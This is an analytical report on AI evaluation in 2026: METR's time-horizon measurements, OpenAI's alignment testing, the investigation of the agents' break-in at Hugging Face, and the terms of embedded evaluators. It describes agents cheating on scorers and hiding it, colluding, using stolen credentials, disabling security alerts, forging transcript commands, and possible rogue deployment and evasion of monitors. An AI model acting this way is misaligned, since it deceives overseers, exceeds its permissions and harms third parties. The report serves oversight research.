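METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also did not think the model reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

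That is a reasonable inference, because a large jump in ability would probably have shown up in some of the other scores. But it is weaker than a direct measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it. METR had stronger evidence for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was consistent with METR's judgement that the model posed little additional risk.

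METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing what it had done, and had told METR about it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It praised the company for monitoring internal use and for not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. However, a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that is better hidden. METR acknowledged that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. It said that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

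### Three reasons why a measurement fails

Tasks can be too short to measure a model's horizon. To estimate one, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on the model's ability, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If three people each attempted 30 tasks of 100 hours, they would need 9,000 hours in total, or four and a half working years.

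The human times also add uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the average as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems much more secure than any single model's score. The trend could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

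The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

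Scoring that the model can exploit is a separate problem and can affect tasks of any length. Evaluators can fix bugs, better protect the scoring program and read what the model did. But they have to notice each exploit first, and longer runs give them more to read. They also have to decide which shortcuts count as cheating, which is not always obvious when a task's instructions are loose.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make results misleading even when the tasks are long enough and the scoring is sound. A model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or deliberately do badly to appear less capable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. However, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours came from how METR scored the model's cheating. Cheating and evaluation awareness can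 each occur without the other.

### What the November update added

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measures public models on the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months.

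Models did less well on work that needs judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This can be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, because a design could meet a minimum standard of competence without being something METR would want to run. If so, models are getting better at this kind of work but can't yet do it well enough to help METR's staff. The verdicts come from specialists at one organisation, and evaluators elsewhere might set the bar differently.

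The longer tasks address the part of the June problem caused by tasks being too short. But if METR estimates how long people would take on them instead of timing people, some of the uncertainty moves from the model's results to the human times. A model can also still exploit automatic scoring on longer tasks. Open-ended work judged by people gives it fewer opportunities, since there may be no hidden test to find, but human judges are slow and may disagree. Neither change stops a model from recognising that it is being tested. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

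Assessors can also look at how models do on the work that people already give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing code for the software that runs finished models (25 per cent).

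In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

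Some of this gap is expected. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would keep the success rate down. But these explanations probably don't account for the whole gap, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the agents' work as a whole.

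### Fixed tests, observation and auditor agents

Observing real use is also one of three approaches in OpenAI's late 2026 post on measuring alignment. Another is running a set of fixed tests. When the company finds a way that a model misbehaves, it often builds a test for it and runs the test on later models. These tests cover, for example, whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal, hides an obstacle from the user, deletes things it shouldn't or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare models and notice when an old fault returns. But the tests cover only faults that someone has thought of, and a setting that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

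OpenAI checked how evaluation awareness affects such tests by comparing them with real use. It looked at models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself as well as the task. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one might expect them to behave better in tests, where they suspect someone is watching.

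OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the explanation is how a model interprets the test's purpose. A model might, for instance, treat a warning as an obstacle that the testers want it to overcome. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them. It was less reliable for estimating how often a model would ignore a real warning. These results cover one kind of behaviour at one company, and another test could err in the opposite direction.

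The second approach, observation, begins during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors how its staff use the models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few test designers would have anticipated this misunderstanding, which arose in ordinary work.

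Observation has weaknesses that fixed tests don't. Users and tasks change, so a difference between two months may have little to do with the model. OpenAI's researchers also use the models differently from other customers. To reduce the first problem, the company runs every model on the same past conversations, the kind of simulation that Williams and colleagues tested. For agents, a second language model imitates the tools' replies, based on recorded exchanges and a copy of the code. This makes comparisons fairer, but an inconsistent reply from an imitated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial.

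In the third approach, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power and has them search for misbehaviour. These auditor agents change a task or its setting, see how the model responds, and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then confirms the findings, turns them into fixed tests, and checks whether its safeguards would have caught the behaviour. An auditor agent can show that a failure is possible, but because it looks for unusual conditions, its success rate is a poor measure of how common the failure is in ordinary use. If it finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the agent may have searched in the wrong places.

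### What observation in use can replace

A company that monitors its medical chatbot in use can see what patients ask and how they describe their symptoms. It can measure how often common errors occur and see whether people follow up on a confusing answer. It also observes the whole system, including its filters and users. For faults that are frequent, visible and easy to fix, such as wrong opening hours, monitoring may provide better evidence than any test the company could design in advance.

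Monitoring cannot support the first decision to release a model, because nobody has used it yet. A company can start with a small group of users, as Waymo did with its cars, but a small group limits both the harm the company risks and how much it learns. Very rare failures may take years to appear, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Safeguards can also hide problems. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the company learns less about what the model would do if the filter failed.

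Someone must also be able to recognise the failure. The agent that disabled security alerts left a trace that OpenAI's staff could find. But if the chatbot tells a man that his chest pain can wait until morning and he dies, the record may show only a polite conversation that ended normally. The company might never learn of his death unless it had permission to compare its records with those of hospitals.

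Some failures do damage before anyone can correct them. If an agent destroys the only copy of a hospital's records, or a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the company may first learn of the fault from the harm. OpenAI cites failures "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment" as one reason for using auditor agents. A monitor that checks an action before the agent carries it out can prevent such harm if it detects the danger in time, while one that reviews the record the next day can only help prevent a repeat.

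## The Hugging Face investigation: more records than people could read

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers study what the agents had done and why, and the researchers published their findings on 26 August.

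### Three people and six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that they originally planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

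They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise more of its systems after that date.

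The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the unreleased model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

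Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. They probably worked longer days, but even at 16 hours a day they could have read only about a quarter of the messages and files. One minute each is also an optimistic estimate, because many messages were strings of abbreviations that made sense only to someone who knew what the agent had been doing.

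The investigators also did a lot of work away from OpenAI's offices, repeatedly drafting and revising their findings between 1 and 21 August, though they give no total hours. This time was of limited use for reading the record. In several places they note that they added a detail after leaving the premises and could not go back to confirm it.

The transcripts were a much bigger obstacle than the messages. Many ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text). If the average were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 working years.

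### What the AI agents read and what people checked

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. They ran 12 sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some surrounding text and wrote a summary.

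The investigators read many messages themselves, along with passages from the transcripts. An AI agent picked most of these passages, but some were chosen at random and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. In a post on X, Greenblatt wrote that they did their best to check the most important claims by hand. They also tried to get the agents to set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge it.

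The investigators could check some results against known facts. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they had agents build a method to estimate the times. OpenAI retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. In a larger test with about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

Wijk and colleagues report other errors in the analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to tamper with records from attempts to trick the scoring program that the researchers merged the two categories.

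The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

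The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage it to do the same.

Delegation also left people with too much to read, because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading a thousand pages at two minutes each would take one person more than 33 hours, without checking any claims. The investigators didn't have time to make much use of the results of some sweeps, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

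They defend using AI, saying a similar investigation in the same time would otherwise have been "completely infeasible". That seems right. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, which fits METR's later finding that models do worse on work that needs judgement.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Accounts published before the outside findings, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the goal simply as stealing test solutions.

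The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given such tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had not included that check in its version, so they could simply have submitted the answer.

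An AI agent analysed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and tagged each transcript with every motive expressed in it. Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The analysis agent judged the main motive to be interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent and getting solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

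The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. The figures for the main motive are less certain, because an agent might look for old records to find a solution or to learn about scoring. The general conclusion is stronger because it also explains why agents that could already generate the answers kept working. However, it relies on the agents' chains of thought, which may not capture everything that influenced their actions.

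The agents' reasoning also showed that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

### Which conclusions hold up

One genuine record is enough to establish that something happened. If an AI agent points to a message in which one attacker gives another stolen credentials, a person can check it by reading the message and its context, no matter how many similar messages the agent missed. The break-in also left evidence outside OpenAI. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

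The total of about 700 attackers comes from a sweep that could have counted some agents wrongly and missed others. But even if one in five of the agents it counted had not taken part, at least 500 would have, so the conclusion that this was a large joint effort doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Showing that something did not happen is much harder. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did. They also found little reasoning about deceiving people, and no agent that succeeded in editing its past record. Each of these findings depends on the sweeps catching the relevant cases. If a sweep had an even chance of catching any given case, it would miss a single case half the time, and would miss all of three cases one time in eight. Misses are more likely when the agents are trying to hide what they did.

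Some agents had found a way to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. An early sweep for deception missed this. The investigators discovered it on their third visit and eventually found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The improved sweep still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones because a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

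The investigators also checked how complete their records were. On the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack, and could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board.

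With the larger set of transcripts, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six of the other seven. Based on this sample, the true share of messages with no identifiable author could be as high as about 5 per cent, so the set almost certainly included most of the agents that posted on the board. Its record of what each agent did was less complete, because many transcripts had gaps. The investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board. The test could not detect agents that never used the board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere.

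A negative finding also applies only to the period studied. The agents had tried to replace their impossible tasks with easier versions, and the investigators had not seen this succeed by 13 July. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that, according to OpenAI's report, agents found the earlier messages on 19 July, built on them and succeeded.

### METR's proposal for incident investigations

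On 28 July, the day before the investigators' first visit, METR published a proposal describing what a fuller investigation would involve. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

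Under the proposal, investigators would examine the misbehaviour, including which models were involved, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned changes would fix it.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. For the most thorough work, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour still appears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

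The August investigation was the narrower kind. The team had transcripts and interviews, but it could not run the main model or study its training. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it prevented anyone from testing what the model would do under different instructions. A company could instead keep a copy on an isolated computer and let investigators use it under supervision, though the company would first have to be sure the isolation worked.

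### What more time, sampling and better tools would change

More time helped. Greenblatt wrote that the team learned about the falsified commands, the main coordinating agent and the structure of the agents' projects only on the third visit, and properly understood many of these only on the last day. He semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". In November, Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, said the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". METR and three other organisations have since agreed to do further assessments at OpenAI.

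Some checks would need only a little more time. People could review the evidence for the motives of all 100 sampled agents in 25 hours, at 15 minutes per agent. They could also review a random sample of passages that the sweeps had not flagged, to estimate how much the sweeps miss. Finally, they could plant examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the analysis agents find, as testers do with automated graders.

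Sampling is much less useful for finding rare events. Suppose people read 300 of the 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random, and found no agent that had deceived its supervisors. At 95 per cent confidence, there could still be up to 11 such agents in the full set. Reading those 300 transcripts at 50 hours each would take one person seven and a half working years. Investigators would have to sample short passages instead, and could easily miss a deception that took place over several days.

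Better records would remove some uncertainty that more reading cannot. If OpenAI had logged every command on a separate machine that the agents could not reach, investigators could have compared those logs with the transcripts and found the falsified entries directly. Recording the exact time of each action would also have spared the team from reconstructing the times. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

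Better AI analysts would help too, but Greenblatt thinks that agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand those projects, even with AI help. His analysis agents were about as capable as the attackers, and each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. He expects later incidents to be harder to investigate, because the agents may be more numerous and more capable, and may no longer reason in readable language. One investigation can't establish a trend, and the team got better results from its agents as it adjusted their instructions. But the team could check those results because the attackers had written down much of what they were doing in English.

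## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: access, staffing and independence

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack began after the damage was done, worked from records that OpenAI gave them, and had six days on OpenAI's premises. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works on a developer's premises or within its internal systems, can start before anything goes wrong and investigate whatever looks odd. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators. The agreements that followed differ in how much the evaluators can see, whom they can talk to, who pays them and what they may publish. METR had already tried some of these terms in the spring.

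### One threat at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It examines one threat rather than the companies' overall safety. METR calls this threat a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents that run on their own inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents that the companies already used could start one, and how well it would survive the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

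METR split the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. The split is useful because each part needs different evidence. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought. It also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

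To judge whether agents had the means to carry out a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Some of the tasks that agents completed would take people weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which a rogue deployment would need to stay hidden.

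To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private accounts and its own tests. It charted each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it did to conceal this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which seems right given how often models recognise a test.

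To assess opportunity, METR examined how the companies monitored their agents and how well the models performed when they could not write out their reasoning. The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads it has a good chance of noticing a plan. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and found weaknesses, but METR judged that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

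METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to stop it. METR expected this to change within months. Its warning looks sound after the Hugging Face attack in July, in which hundreds of agents organised a joint project that nobody had authorised. The attack was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

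This narrow question excludes customers who misuse a model, users whom a model misleads, and every developer that did not take part. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers cannot tell whether one was much worse than the others.

The terms of the exercise left other gaps. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so a fifth company could have started and left before the report on the other four came out. If companies tend to leave when the findings look bad, the published results will be too favorable. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redaction mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question.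 However, the companies had no right to approve the public report. That was better than the terms METR got a month later, when OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September. Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least US$1 billion over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said it was still working out the details.

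CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic set out in October. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's.

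METR, a non-profit that takes no fee, is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, which it pays, are at an early stage and have more limited access and publication rights.

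OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research, which specialises in models that covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI told NPR that all four may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

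| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Four claims about covert subversion | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of monitoring may follow | Goodfire: model internals during training. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests |
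| People and duration | Six people; end date not reported | Investment planned over five years; team size not reported | Six people for four months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Promised in September; details unsettled | Approved contacts; OpenAI must be told about others | Not reported | Goodfire works with OpenAI's researchers; Transluce not reported |
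| Internal records | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | More limited than METR's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of interventions | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Goodfire: model internals. Transluce: not reported |
| Payment | METR accepts none | Anthropic pays | Not reported | METR accepts none | Not reported |
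| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | More limited than METR's | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | After OpenAI's redactions | After OpenAI's redactions |
| Described by | CNA, UA.News | The Straits Times, ITPro, CNA | Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio | Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio | Mowshowitz, ITPro |

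Anthropic gives one outside group a broad view of the company, while OpenAI gives each of four groups a specific task. OpenAI's approach brings in a wider range of skills, and a specialist with a clear task may get further in four months than a generalist. But a problem that falls between two assigned areas, such as managers making a risky decision after a monitor raises an alarm, may be outside the scope of all four groups.

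### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's work is the clearest example of a claim-based assessment. The assessors start with a claim specific enough to be shown false, decide what evidence would count against it, and report how well the evidence supports it. The Copenhagen panel had planned a similar check. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert efforts to work against its developer's intentions.

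The first claim is that training did not give the model an incentive for subversion. Suppose a model earned a higher reward on coding tasks whenever it quietly switched off a failing test. It might learn to do this and to hide it, although nobody intended either. Tests of the finished model could miss this behavior if the model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. For this reason, Apollo Research has argued that outsiders should also examine intermediate versions of a model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI will provide selected material of this kind.

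The other three claims are that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on these three claims.

The value of the third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Imagine an assessor who thinks, before looking at any records, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion inside the company. The records contain no sign of it. If monitors would have caught such an attempt 95 times in 100, the chance that one took place falls to

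(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

If they would have caught it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5.3 per cent, so the same clean record removes less than half of the original doubt. An assessor who could not work out how easy subversion is to detect would have little idea which figure to believe.

Failures can spread in the other direction too. If Apollo finds that training did reward concealment, a good result on the second claim becomes less reassuring, because a model that has learned to conceal things might also conceal them from the testers. The four claims concern only subversion, so all of them could hold for a model that gives dangerous medical advice by mistake.

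A claim-based assessment makes it easier for readers to see what is missing. Apollo has said that its reports will list the questions it could not assess, and a gap in the evidence for one claim is much easier to interpret than a general caution at the front of a report. But someone has to choose the claims, and anything they leave out may go unexamined. In its study of OpenAI's training run, METR instead sets its own priorities within the chosen run and searches for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This approach is more likely to find something that nobody had thought to make a claim about, but if METR finds nothing, readers will know less about what that result means.

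### What outsiders have found from the inside

The new agreements have produced few public results so far, and most of the evidence comes from earlier work. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI, and the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in its internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

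OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An outsider who reads the summary can be fairly confident that the problems existed but has to take OpenAI's word that they were fixed. It would help if evaluators could return to check the fixes, and they may be able to do so during METR's second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR and OpenAI have agreed to in outline.

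METR's other recent work at Anthropic, an investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, produced a larger finding. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The project is still the best public example of what deep access can provide.

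Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff surveys, and the company's own analyses of the question. It conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, probably the best informed at the company on this subject, met with METR often, collected data and commented on its analysis. METR could hardly have done the work without their help, but their role also meant that much of the evidence came through the company under study.

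METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

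According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this number was uncertain. If the doubling is right and the contributions are additive, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

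Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and an individual's productivity is not the same as a company's. The two numbers could still be consistent. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

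The 2× estimate has its own weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in work that needs judgement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so an evaluator who had left halfway through might have published a different conclusion.

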